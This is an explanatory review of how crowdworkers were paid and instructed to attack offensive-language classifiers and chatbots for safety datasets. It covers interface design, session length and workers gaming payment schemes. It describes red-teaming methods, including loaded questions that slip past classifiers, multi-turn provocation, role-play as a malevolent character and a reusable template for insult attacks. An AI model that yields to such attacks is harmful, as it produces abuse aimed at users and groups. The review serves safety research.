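# Task Design and Worker Welfare in Crowdsourced Adversarial Safety Data

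## What adversarial crowdworkers were asked to do

In adversarial data collection, researchers pay people to make a model fail and use the results as training examples for a safety system. A worker, usually someone paid by the task on an online platform, writes messages to a live model, called the target model, and sees how it responds. An attack is any message or conversation written to make the target model fail. Researchers keep the attacks, train a safer model on them and, in some projects, send the workers back to try again. Starting in 2019, they used the method on offensive-language classifiers and then on chatbots. It raises the practical problems of how to set up the work so that it produces useful attacks and how to protect people who spend hours writing and reading abuse.

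The idea came from computer security, where a 2016 project had people look for holes in other people's programs. Language researchers borrowed the format a year later, with one team building systems and another writing sentences to break them. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers do the breaking and added a repair stage, in which they retrained the model on whatever had beaten it. The team, mostly at Facebook AI Research, had in mind the recent case of Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which its developers shut down after users goaded it into offensive posts.

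### Why ordinary toxic comments were not enough

Researchers usually trained offensive-language classifiers, which sort messages into offensive and safe, on comments gathered from the web. Dinan and colleagues began with a standard dataset, Wikipedia Toxic Comments, drawn from the talk pages where editors discuss articles. About a tenth of the comments are offensive. On comments held back from training, their classifier had an F1 score of 83.4 out of 100. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of flagged messages that are offensive and recall *R* is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags, so a low value of either lowers the score.

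Crowdworkers were asked to fool the classifier. They had two tries at each of five points and scored 4.56 points on average.

The held-out comments had the same origin as the training comments, so a classifier could do well on them by relying on cues such as profanity. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the weakness to how such datasets are collected. Hate is rare in ordinary traffic, so collectors often search for it by keyword, which skews what they find. Of 63 abusive-language datasets in an earlier review, 27 came from Twitter. Words like "gay" appear so often in the toxic portion of some datasets that a model can treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Classifiers can also flag slurs even when the people they target have reclaimed them. They can miss hate that is misspelled, written with a few digits in place of letters, sarcastic, or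 aimed at a group that the training data barely covers.

More data of the same kind did not solve this problem. Vidgen and colleagues trained their first target model on 11 public datasets totaling 468,928 entries, but 54.7 percent of their annotators' first-round entries still fooled it. Many of those annotators were still learning the task, and nobody had told them where the model was weak.

Dinan and colleagues also had workers write offensive messages with no model to beat. They collected 3,000 of these and 3,000 attacks, then trained the same kind of classifier on each set, together with the Wikipedia comments. When tested on attacks, the classifier trained on plain offensive messages scored an F1 of 41.8, and the one trained on attacks scored 67.6. This comparison somewhat favors the second classifier, because its test data resembled its training data. The second classifier also did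 worse on the plain messages, scoring 83.7 against 88.0. But people do try to get around deployed systems, and training on plain messages prepared the classifier poorly for those attacks.

### Getting offensive text past a classifier

In the 2019 task, workers wrote offensive text and a classifier judged it. Dinan and colleagues gave workers one rule, that a message was offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with "someone you just met online." They chose this wording to avoid imposing their own definition.

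Workers then had to write a message that they believed was not OK but that the classifier would mark as OK. Half the time they also received a topic from a list of 1,365 that included Gouda cheese, bowling and Arnold Schwarzenegger. They scored a point if the classifier marked the message as OK, and had one more attempt if it didn't. Each round consisted of five such contests. Points did not earn workers money, but the researchers gave bonuses for good effort. From the second round onward, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest retrained one.

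In a later version of the task, workers saw part of a chat between two people getting to know each other and wrote an offensive next line. The context allowed a different kind of attack, because a line such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless alone but cruel as an answer to someone asking whether to hurt themselves. As before, workers wrote the offensive text themselves, and their target was a classifier.

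Vidgen and colleagues asked annotators to write hateful text that the classifier would miss and harmless text that it would flag as hateful. From the second round on, half the entries were perturbations, which are existing entries changed just enough to reverse their labels. For example, an annotator might change the target of an insult from black people to the local council. Annotators wrote the perturbations without seeing the model's response, so about 15,000 of the dataset's 41,255 entries are not strictly adversarial.

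### Provoking a chatbot

People wrote all of that text. A chatbot produces its own, and a classifier hardened against human insults has not been trained on conversations between a person and a bot. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) therefore asked workers to chat with a bot and try to keep the conversation natural while pushing the bot toward an unsafe reply.

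*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of such a job from the worker's side. Red teaming is a security term for attacking your own side's defences to find weaknesses. The researchers hired most of their workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where each paid unit of work is called a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, and a worker accepts one before starting.

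Workers first read rules that included a warning about sensitive content. Their goal was to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" in an open-ended conversation. They were told to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, stay on one subject per attack, and pick subjects within their own tolerance for risk. After agreeing to the terms, they entered a short description of the planned attack and sent a first message. They then received two possible replies, selected the more harmful one, and continued for about four turns. At the end, they rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Each task consisted of five conversations, typically on five different topics. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per task and could then take another.

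Showing two replies at each turn doubles the worker's chances of eliciting a harmful one, and each selection also labels which reply is more harmful. Ganguli and colleagues used these labels to train a preference model, which gives more harmful replies lower scores, and used that model to make other versions of the assistant safer. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The workers did not know which version they were talking to.

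Xu and colleagues asked workers to hold 14-message conversations, counting both sides, and to estimate after every reply how many people would find it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10 percent, under half, or more than half. Three other workers checked the labels afterwards.

What counts as a successful attack depends on the target. When a worker attacks a classifier, software can immediately check whether the classifier passed the message, leaving only the question of whether the message is offensive. No such automatic check exists for a chatbot's reply, so an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is based on the worker's own judgment, an automatic score, or the ratings of reviewers paid to assess other people's attacks and the replies to them. Ganguli and colleagues recorded the workers' own ratings and the preference model's scores for the whole collection,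 and had reviewers rate a sample of 1,000 attacks.

Workers on the chatbot task could also, in principle, stay polite throughout and still get the bot to write offensive messages, but few did so consistently. About 40 percent of the messages in the collection by Xu and colleagues are offensive, and workers wrote two thirds of those.

### LaMDA's three kinds of conversation

Google's data collection for LaMDA, a family of chatbot models, was only partly adversarial. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, asked participants for three kinds of conversation, with one kind in each session. In natural conversations, participants talked about anything they liked. In sensitive conversations, they had to open with a subject they considered controversial, polarizing or uncomfortable. In adversarial conversations, they tried on every exchange to provoke an unsafe statement.

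Those last instructions defined unsafe statements in writing, covering harm, bias, misinformation and replies that made no sense. When the bot produced such a statement, participants pressed a thumbs-down button and could choose a reason from a menu. If this happened within the first five exchanges, they stopped after the fifth. If it hadn't happened after ten, they moved on. A consent form explained the purpose of the study. The researchers also told participants that the bot had no safety filters and that they could end the session if they didn't like what they saw.

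Other workers then rated all 48,348 replies and judged 41,810 of them safe. That proportion is a poor measure of how well LaMDA resisted attack, because it combines all three kinds of conversation. Thoppilan and colleagues held back only adversarial conversations for the evaluation set.

A mixture like this supplies the examples of acceptable text that any safety filter needs. Dinan and colleagues took safe messages from an existing set of friendly chats, adding nine for each offensive message. Vidgen and colleagues had their annotators write their own.

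### The main collections

All five collections predate 2023, and so do the models that people attacked in them.

| Collection | Target model | Who did the attacking | Size | Unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues, 2019 | Offensive-language classifier, retrained between rounds | Crowdworkers | 3,000 single messages and 3,000 replies in a conversation | A round of five points, two tries at each |
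| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | Ten chatbots, one of them deliberately hostile | Crowdworkers | 5,784 conversations, 78,874 messages from both sides | One conversation of 14 messages |
| Vidgen and colleagues, 2020 | Hate-speech classifier, retrained between rounds | 20 trained annotators, paid by the hour | 41,255 entries, about 15,000 of them perturbations | One entry, within flexible hours over four months |
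| Thoppilan and colleagues, 2022 | LaMDA, without safety filters | 106 volunteers (repeat participants counted again) and 20 crowdworkers, all in the US | About 8,000 conversations of all three kinds, 48,000 turns | One conversation of five to ten exchanges |
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | AI assistant in four types and three sizes | 324 US crowdworkers, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from the freelance site Upwork | 38,961 attacks | Five conversations |

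The dataset sizes aren't directly comparable, because an entry in the hate-speech data may be one sentence, while an attack on Anthropic's assistant is a conversation. The participants also differed. The hate-speech annotators were a small hired team with extensive training and regular feedback, and some of Google's participants were its employees. Only part of what follows about platform workers will apply to these annotators and employees.

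### What the requester wants

The requester, Mechanical Turk's term for the person or company commissioning the work, wants successful and varied attacks, correct labels, low costs, and unharmed workers. These aims conflict. A worker who has found a trick that works has good reason to reuse it, which raises the number of successful attacks but not their variety. Checking labels means paying reviewers to read abuse they didn't write, which adds to both costs and exposure, the amount and kind of toxic material that a person writes or reads on the job.

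Vidgen and colleagues favored accuracy and welfare. They kept the team to 20 annotators because they could only hire, train and look after a limited number to the standard they wanted. With so few people, the dataset might reflect their individual habits. To guard against this, they drew about half of each test set from annotators whose work was not in the training data.

Ganguli and colleagues recruited a large number of crowdworkers and got a much wider range of people. However, they weren't sure the workers could judge whether some attacks had succeeded. For example, someone who doesn't know chemistry can ask a chatbot how to make methamphetamine but can't tell whether the answer would work. They also describe fully manual red teaming as expensive and possibly slow at scale, even with a crowd.

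### Who does the work now

Alternatives to the anonymous crowd already existed in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues mention that domain experts had red teamed the image generator DALL-E 2, and that other researchers had begun using language models to write attacks, starting from the conversations that Xu's workers had produced. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026), which announces a workshop at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, presents human and automated attacks as parts of one job. The organizers address practitioners in universities, companies and nonprofits. They want methods for calibrating automated attacks against human expertise, along with scenario libraries and role prompts for the people who still attack by hand. A workshop announcement is weak evidence of how the hours divide between people and software.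 But the organizers do put the well-being of human red teamers on the agenda next to scale, and they warn that companies have adopted generative AI faster than anyone has built the means to red team it responsibly.

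## Instructions, interface and session length

Workers need some idea of what counts as a failure before they can attack a model. They get it from the instructions, and researchers have differed a good deal over how precisely to define failure.

### Defining the target

Dinan and colleagues asked workers to judge offensiveness by what would be acceptable in a friendly chat with someone met online, a setting meant to suggest a public forum. Most people know how they would talk to a stranger, so workers could apply this test without training. Two workers also checked each safe message in the dataset against the same wording, so the offensive and safe examples were judged by the same standard.

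This standard covers rudeness better than it covers harm. In one conversation from the dataset, a person mentions that they love to read, and the offensive reply is "reading the menu doesnt count." This mild jab carries the same label as a threat, while a polite message explaining how to cheat a pensioner might pass. That gap hardly matters for a filter meant to catch insults, but it does for an assistant that answers questions.

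Ganguli and colleagues, who had such an assistant to test, left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective. They gave workers a short list of example topics and otherwise let them use their own judgment. As a result, workers submitted attacks that a fixed definition might have excluded, including a small cluster that tried to draw out misinformation in subtle ways and another about animal abuse. When reviewers later sorted a sample of the attacks under 20 topic tags, they often needed the tag "Other."

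But an undefined label is hard to interpret. Two workers who both call a reply harmful may object to different things, and reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Open instructions also left gaps in the dataset. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs, even though the target models had been trained partly on Python code. They could have told workers that such attacks were possible, but chose not to in order to encourage creativity, and they admit that they don't know the right balance between guidance and creativity. In informal tests, they had also succeeded by asking the assistant to play a malevolent character, a method that is missing from the dataset.

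Xu and colleagues asked workers to guess how many people would object to each reply, which let them flag something that didn't bother them personally. The task screen also listed four categories to aim for: hate speech, personal attacks, profanity, and anything else offensive. This makes the labels' meaning clearer, though each label is still a guess about the public by an English speaker in the United States.

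The wording of instructions can change the results even when workers only compare replies. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers asked crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful harmless replies to evasive ones. The researchers suspect that this instruction lowered the scores of an assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless, and raised the scores of one trained only to be helpful.

Ganguli and colleagues also told their workers to be creative. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which reviews the instructions used in red-teaming, researchers first observed in 1957 that telling people to be creative makes their answers more creative. Later work found limits to the effect, and a 2021 study describes a trade-off between giving people the information that encourages creativity and getting output that is usable and varied.

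### A model to beat

The interface can change what workers write even if the definition stays the same. Dinan and colleagues collected attacks on a classifier, then collected plain offensive messages with the classifier removed and the instructions otherwise identical. Annotators compared 100 messages of each kind without knowing which was which. Profanity appeared in 13 percent of the plain messages and in none of the attacks. The attacks used more negation (23 percent, compared with 12 percent of plain messages) and more figurative language (19 percent, compared with 11), and more of them required knowledge of the world (14 percent, compared with 8). Bullying was less common in the attacks (28 percent, compared with 60), and messages aimed at a protected group were more common (25 percent, compared with 16).

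With samples this small, some of the narrower gaps could be chance, but the move away from swearing is not. In the full collections, 18.2 percent of the plain messages contained a word from a list of bad words, compared with between 1.2 and 2.6 percent in each round of attacks. Workers saw how the classifier labeled each message, so they could learn that swearing didn't work.

### Asking for questions instead of profanity

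A chatbot gives no such verdict, and workers often began by swearing at it or writing something plainly unacceptable. These messages were of little use to Xu and colleagues because existing classifiers already caught them. They replaced the instructions with new ones that suggested open questions about sensitive topics instead of obvious profanity. They estimated the effect with logistic regression, which relates several factors at once to a yes-or-no outcome.

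Here the outcome is whether someone judged a message unsafe. If the probability of that is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the regression has the form

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*I* + *b*₂*U* + *b*₃*H* + *b*₄*T* + *m*

where *I* is 1 for the new instructions and 0 for the old ones, *U* is the message's position in the conversation, *H* is the number of HITs the worker has accepted so far, *T* is the number they eventually completed, and *m* depends on the bot. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the number by which the odds multiply when that factor goes up by one and the others stay fixed. The coefficient of 0.70 for the new instructions, for example, becomes *e*^0.70, or 2.0.

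The researchers ran the regression separately for the bot's replies as the chatting worker judged them, for the same replies as reviewers judged them, and for the worker's own messages. Converted to odds ratios, their coefficients are:

| Change | Unsafe bot reply, judged by the chatting worker | Unsafe bot reply, judged by reviewers | Unsafe message from the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.70 |
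| One message later in the conversation | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Twelve messages later | 5.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| One more HIT accepted so far | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| One more HIT in the worker's eventual total | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.01 (not significant) |

An odds ratio of 2.0 doubles the odds of an unsafe reply but less than doubles the probability. If a reply had a 10 percent chance of being unsafe under the old instructions, a ratio of 2.0 would raise that to 18 percent and a ratio of 1.2 to about 12 percent.

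So the new instructions look much more effective by the chatting workers' labels than by the reviewers'. Part of the gap probably comes from the chatting workers' low threshold for "unsafe". Their label counted as unsafe unless they thought almost nobody would object, so a reply that might upset one person in twenty was enough. Open questions on touchy subjects tend to produce borderline replies, and someone who has just asked a loaded question knows what they were hoping to provoke. The regression also fits this explanation, since at its baseline the chatting worker's odds of calling a reply unsafe are 2.8 times the reviewers' odds.

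There is still a case for trusting the chatting worker. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) accepted this worker's judgment whenever the worker thought at least half the population would object, because the person chatting was usually more engaged in the conversation than someone only reading it. But the reviewers' 1.2 seems the safer number for judging how much the instructions helped, because the reviewers hadn't read the new instructions as part of an assignment to make the bot misbehave.

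### Did the instructions cause the change?

Xu and colleagues say they replaced one set of instructions with another, but they don't report assigning the two sets at random. If the switch happened on a single date, the measured effect could include anything else that changed around then. The regression controls for the bot, the worker's experience and the total number of tasks the worker completed, but not for the date. The researchers warn against using the data to rank the bots, because workers' skill and experience varied during collection.

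Still, workers getting better over time can't easily explain the whole pattern. More experienced workers got more unsafe replies but also wrote more unsafe messages. Under the new instructions, unsafe replies went up while unsafe messages from workers went down, as the instructions asked. A second regression covers only each worker's first HIT, before any practice on earlier ones, and the new instructions still have an odds ratio of about 1.3 by the reviewers' judgment. Neither point replaces random assignment, but together they make a real effect more likely than not.

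Another result from the same study seems to contradict the finding that asking workers for fewer offensive messages produced more failures. The bots replied offensively about a third of the time after an offensive message from a worker, but only 12.9 percent of the time after a safe one.

Roughly 54 percent of the workers' messages in the dataset are offensive. Applying the odds ratio of 0.70 would lower that to about 46 percent. If offensive and safe messages each kept their current success rates, unsafe replies would then fall from about 24 to 22 percent. The regression shows a rise instead. If that rise is real, messages in at least one of the two groups must have become better at drawing unsafe replies.

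The bots' design may explain this. Several of them had a safety classifier that screened both the worker's message and the bot's reply. When a worker swore and the classifier flagged the message, the bot replied with a harmless remark about a random topic. A loaded question with no bad words was more likely to get past the classifier. The researchers counted inappropriate probing questions as unsafe messages, so a worker could follow the new instructions and still write messages that fall in the more successful group. The 12.9 percent also covers every safe message to every bot, including greetings and small talk that nobody meant as an attack.

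By the same figures, about a quarter of all unsafe replies followed a safe message. These replies are worth collecting even if they're harder to get, because a filter that checks only users' messages would miss them.

### Practice and who keeps going

Workers could repeat the task, and those who had completed more HITs got more unsafe replies. This might be because people improve with practice or because less successful workers leave, which is called self-selection. If only the best attackers remain by the tenth HIT, the average on that HIT will be high even if nobody has learned anything. Xu and colleagues tried to separate self-selection from learning by including in their analysis both the number of HITs a worker had completed so far and the worker's eventual total.

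Experience and self-selection both mattered. Ten more HITs of experience multiply the odds that reviewers judge a reply unsafe by about 1.5, and ten more HITs in a worker's eventual total multiply them by about 1.8. The regression on first HITs shows the self-selection more directly, because workers who went on to accept more HITs were already better at provoking the bot on their first. Each additional HIT in a worker's eventual total has a coefficient of 0.1, which compounds to an odds ratio of about 2.7 over ten HITs. The study gives that coefficient to only one decimal place, so the unrounded figure for ten HITs could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.5.

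The researchers think that people who learn to trick the bot are more likely to continue, and they welcome this because it makes collection more efficient. The number of times a worker did the task had no significant relation to how often their own messages were unsafe, so the workers who stayed weren't simply ruder. They may have enjoyed the task more or found it faster. Either way, when a requester lets people repeat the task, a growing share of the dataset comes from the workers it suits.

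The effect of practice is harder to interpret. The odds that a worker's own message was unsafe rise by 8 percent with each HIT, which multiplies them by about 2.2 over ten HITs. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement across HITs to workers finding more effective techniques. Some of the improvement may instead come from workers being offensive more often, which worked about a third of the time.

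Messages from the same worker tend to resemble one another, and the study doesn't mention giving each worker a separate baseline in the regression. Without these baselines, the results would be less certain than the significance tests suggest. Ganguli and colleagues did include them when they compared their target models.

### Why replies got worse as conversations went on

The largest number in the regression is for a message's position in the conversation. Workers wrote first, so the bot's first reply was message 2 and its last was message 14. With a coefficient of 0.14 per message, the odds of an unsafe reply rise by a factor of *e*^(12 × 0.14), or about 5.4, between the first reply and the last. A reply with a 10 percent chance of being unsafe at the start would have a 37 percent chance by the end.

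In the 2020 version, Xu and colleagues say they believe workers were learning the weaknesses of the particular bot they were paired with, and they advise making conversations long enough for this to happen. In the peer-reviewed version, they write only that the pattern "might reflect" such learning, and they don't expect the pattern to hold when users aren't trying to provoke the bot.

Workers could have produced the same rise without learning anything. They had instructions to keep the conversation natural, so many probably opened with small talk and saved the attack for later. The odds that a worker's message was offensive did rise 3.7 times from the first message to the last, and the regression doesn't account for what the worker had just said.

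This can't explain much of the increase. Suppose 38 percent of workers' first messages and 70 percent of their last were offensive, which would fit both the overall share and the measured rise. With success rates of one third for offensive messages and 12.9 percent for the others, unsafe replies would rise from about 21 to 27 percent. The odds ratio would be only 1.4, compared with 5.4 in the regression.

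The conversation itself is a more serious rival explanation. A chatbot generates each reply from the text so far, and these bots frequently copied their input. Earlier work had also found that such models tend to agree with users more than they contradict them. After ten messages of increasingly nasty talk, some of it from the bot itself, another nasty reply fits the context no matter who is typing or what they have learned.

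Other experiments show that context can matter even when nobody learns about a particular opponent. When Dinan and colleagues moved from standalone messages to replies within a chat, workers' average score against the classifiers rose from 1.6 to 2.89 out of 5, and their messages got shorter. However, these workers were attacking classifiers, the strongest of which had been trained on single messages. Recent tests on language models use attacks prepared in advance, so nobody adapts to the target during the attack. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports more successful attacks as the number of turns increases. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make payments, extra turns greatly increased unauthorized transfers for one family of attacks and made little difference for the others.

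None of this shows which explanation is right for the bots of 2020. A researcher could test this by taking a message that worked late in a conversation and sending it to the same bot at the start of a new one. If it fails there, its original success depended largely on the earlier messages. Another test would have a worker talk to the same bot twice. A worker who had learned the bot's weaknesses should succeed early in the second conversation, while an effect of context would have to build up again. The original dialogues are public, so a researcher could also rerun the regression with the offensiveness of all earlier messages included.

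The answer would affect how long a session needs to be. Several short conversations with one bot could work as well as a long one if workers need time to learn, but not if the conversation's context is the cause.

### Two replies at every turn

Session length gives workers more chances by adding turns. Ganguli and colleagues added chances within each turn by showing two replies.

A second reply can at most double the chance of finding a failure. If the assistant answers a given message harmfully with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of two independent replies is harmful is

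1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*²

A second reply almost doubles the chance of seeing a rare failure, from 1 percent to 1.99 percent. A 10 percent chance rises to 19 percent, and a 50 percent chance to 75 percent. The gain is smaller if the assistant responds consistently to each message. If one message in ten always draws a harmful reply and the other nine never do, the chance is 10 percent with either one reply or two. A model sampled at a high temperature would come closer to the earlier figures. The formula and the method both extend to any number of replies, but the researchers used two to keep the interface simple.

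For each message, one of their target models generated 16 replies, ranked them with the preference model, and showed the worker only the two least harmful. The worker then chose the more harmful of those two.

The workers' choices also served as training data for the preference model, and a task of five conversations with four turns each can produce 20 labeled pairs. In the usual form of preference model, training adjusts the scores *s* so that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*s*A − *s*B)), the same logistic curve as in the regression. This method doesn't require anyone to define a scale of harm. The researchers also asked workers to rate how harmful and how actionable the replies were, but saw no clear signal in the ratings and left them out of their results.

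However, a choice between two replies shows only which one the worker found more harmful, not how harmful either was. Workers had to choose even when both replies were harmless, and a "less harmful" reply can still be terrible. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes how Anthropic trained models on such data, reports that workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred one reply. These ratings at least separate clear choices from near ties.

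The same paper raises a bigger objection. Each conversation continued from the reply the worker picked, so red-teaming conversations kept moving in a harmful direction. The researchers wanted workers to be able to exploit the models fully, but came to believe that this rule made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They recommend that others training harmless dialogue models have users mainly pick the reply that moves the conversation in a better direction. The original rule could cause difficulty because, if the worse reply always stays in the conversation, the data will contain few examples of an assistant that turns down a bad request and then carries on being useful.

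Workers rated about 35 percent of their attacks as successful, but they had picked the worse of two replies at every turn. An ordinary user gets only one reply, so they would probably see fewer failures from the same messages.

### Choices for the designer

A designer first has to decide how much to tell workers about what counts as harmful. For a narrow filter, an everyday standard like the one from 2019 is quick to explain and applies equally to safe and unsafe examples. For a general assistant, it makes more sense to leave harm undefined, but each worker should then explain in a sentence what was harmful about the reply, so that the reason for the label isn't lost. The short plan that Ganguli and colleagues collected before each attack records what the worker intended, which isn't always what the assistant did wrong.

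Anyone who rewrites the instructions partway through can learn much more by randomly giving half the workers the old version and half the new one for a while. This loses some efficiency if the new version is better, but it would remove the main doubt about the only numerical estimate here of the effect of better instructions.

How long a session should be depends on what the conversations are for. Xu and colleagues trained safety classifiers on different amounts of context and tested each with the amount it was trained on. The F1 score was 76.6 with only the latest message, 80.0 with the last two, 80.6 with four and 80.4 with six. Using more than four messages did not improve the score, so long conversations are more useful for finding failures that short ones don't reach than for teaching a classifier about context. They also expose the worker to abuse for longer.

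Longer conversations raise the success rate per conversation even if the bot's chance of failing on each reply stays the same. With a constant 10 percent chance of an unsafe reply, four replies give a 34 percent chance of at least one failure and seven give 52 percent. Of the 14-message conversations, 79 percent contained at least one offensive reply from the bot, though only about 24 percent of all its replies were offensive. Comparing collections with different conversation lengths therefore requires the rate per reply.

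When the interface shows two replies, designers have to decide which one the conversation continues from. Continuing from the worse reply suits a search for the most serious failures. Anthropic's researchers advise continuing from the better one when the goal is to train an assistant. A project that has both goals can ask workers to mark the more harmful reply every time, then have the software choose at random which reply stays in the conversation.

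## Points, bonuses and quotas, and how workers gamed them

The rule for what earns pay or a bonus affects which attacks are worth a worker's time. Requesters have paid for hours, completed tasks, successful attacks, successes that reviewers confirmed, and beating other workers. Workers can game all of these, though some much more easily than others.

No known experiment randomly assigns people to different payment rules and compares the safety attacks they write. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews 228 red-teaming exercises, 38 of which used human attackers. The incentives ranged from fixed pay and prize money to appeals to help make AI safer. The paper's own experiment varied only the instructions and used language models to write the attacks, so it did not test the effect of pay. The evidence on payment therefore comes from what researchers noticed while collecting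 their own data, from related work such as question answering, and from arithmetic.

### By the hour or by the task

Ganguli and colleagues paid workers $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations on Mechanical Turk and $20 an hour on Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 to $19 an hour. California's minimum wage was $15 an hour at the time.

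Workers paid by the hour have no reason to rush, but they can also slow down without losing pay. At the Upwork rate of $20 an hour, each attack costs the requester $2 if a worker produces ten an hour and $4 if they produce five. Someone has to monitor the pace, which is easier with a small team like the 20 annotators whom Vidgen and colleagues paid by the hour.

Workers paid by the set earn more per hour by finishing sooner. A $7.50 set pays $15 an hour if it takes 30 minutes and $45 if it takes 10. At the higher rate, hourly pay rises from $19 to $57. A bonus for careful work would have to add at least $30 an hour to match the gain from working faster.

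Some workers saved time with a template attack. They reused the sentence "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y" many times, changing the group or the letter to produce a new attack. Ganguli and colleagues describe the results as low-quality data and attribute them to the incentive on Mechanical Turk to complete as many tasks as possible in the time available.

The task made this easy. The researchers didn't enforce the four-turn length, and most conversations had between one and four turns, so a single message and a reply could count toward the set as much as a long attempt. Workers had to enter a plan first, but they could reuse a plan as easily as a message.

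The explanation is plausible but untested. Ganguli and colleagues don't report how many attacks came from templates, how long those sets took, or whether the hourly workers on Upwork used templates less. Even that last comparison would be weak evidence, because there were only 17 Upwork workers, and they may have differed from the others in ways that led them to choose a different platform.

### What a distinct attack costs

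When a requester pays $7.50 for a set of five attacks, each attack costs $1.50 if all five are different. If they all follow one template, the requester has paid $7.50 for one idea. If the worker reuses that template for three sets, the requester has paid $22.50 for that one idea.

A few workers who use templates can noticeably change a whole collection, because they also work faster. Suppose workers put in 100 hours in total, an ordinary set takes 30 minutes, a template set takes 10, and the templates add almost nothing new.

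| | Everyone writes varied attacks | A tenth of the hours go to templates |
|---|---|---|
| Sets completed | 200 | 240 |
| Attacks collected | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Total cost at $7.50 a set | $1,500 | $1,800 |
| Distinct attacks | 1,000 | about 900 |
| Cost per attack | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Cost per distinct attack | $1.50 | $2.00 |

Template attacks take a tenth of the hours but make up a quarter of the dataset. A requester who tracks only the cost per attack would see nothing wrong. If the same workers earned $15 an hour instead, the 900 distinct attacks would cost $1,500, or $1.67 each, no matter how many template attacks the workers also submitted.

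Template attacks can be useful, since repeating a request with a different group named each time could show that an assistant insults some groups more readily than others. But software can fill in the template, so there is no need to pay workers to do it or to have them read the answers.

In question answering, *Models in the Loop* (2021) also found that raw output can mislead. The researchers gave people software that helped them write questions to fool a model. Some versions slowed the writers down but reduced the time spent per validated question that fooled the model, so a requester judging them by questions per hour would have rejected them.

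### Points with no cash value

Dinan and colleagues gave the points in their game no cash value. They paid a separate bonus for good effort, but the paper doesn't explain how they judged effort.

Average scores fell as the researchers retrained the classifier, then partly recovered when workers wrote replies within a chat. The paper also reports how many messages got past the classifiers. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the paper's figures, and the 50-cent bonus is hypothetical.

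| Round | Average score out of 5 | Messages that got through | Messages per success | Bonus per round at 50 cents a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% | 1.3 | $2.28 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 31.1% | 3.2 | $1.28 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 18.3% | 5.5 | $0.80 |
| Replies in a chat | 2.89 | 76.8% | 1.3 | $1.45 |

If the points had been worth money, a worker's bonus would have dropped by 65 percent between the first round and the third. Each success would also have taken about four times as many messages. To keep the bonus per message constant, the researchers would have had to raise the bonus per point from 50 cents to about $2.

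The figures for the chat version don't fit together. If each message gets through with probability *q* and a worker has two independent tries, the expected score is

5 × (1 − (1 − *q*)²)

This gives 4.7, 2.6 and 1.7 for the first three rounds, close to the reported scores. For replies in a chat it gives 4.7, far above 2.89. One of the two figures may be wrong, or they may cover different messages. Both suggest that the chat version was easier than the third round, but by different amounts.

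When pay depends on successful attacks, workers earn less each time the target model improves. Those with better options would probably leave, and those who stay would have more reason to repeat whatever still works. This would happen just when new kinds of attack are most valuable to the requester, because the old kinds have stopped working.

Points with no cash value also remove a reason to cheat. The software didn't check whether a message was actually offensive, so a worker could have scored five out of five with harmless messages. Dinan and colleagues report that the messages they collected were clearly offensive, but workers might have behaved differently if each message could have earned them 50 cents.

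The researchers chose points partly because earlier work had shown that turning data collection into a game improved the data. However, the study they cite, on a competition called Mechanical Turker Descent, paid cash to the winners, so it doesn't show that points alone help.

### Paying for each success

Researchers in question answering have paid workers directly for fooling a model. A worker reads a short passage, writes a question about it and highlights the answer, and the model then tries to answer. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, paid $0.75 for five questions, which took workers two to three minutes, and another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, so a worker who fooled it every time doubled their pay. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) reports a base rate of $2.00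 per question and a $1.00 bonus for fooling the model.

In the first of these studies, the software compared the model's answer with the one the worker had highlighted and counted the model as wrong if they overlapped too little. A worker could therefore earn the bonus by asking an easy question and highlighting the wrong answer. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about 20 percent of the questions. If at least a fifth of a writer's checked examples were wrong, the researchers threw out everything that person had written. This protected the dataset, but the bonus still depended only on the model's error.

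The study randomly assigned its workers to three groups. Two groups each tried to fool a different model, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. Only the workers trying to fool a model could earn the bonus, so a difference between them and the third group could come from the money, the model's responses or both.

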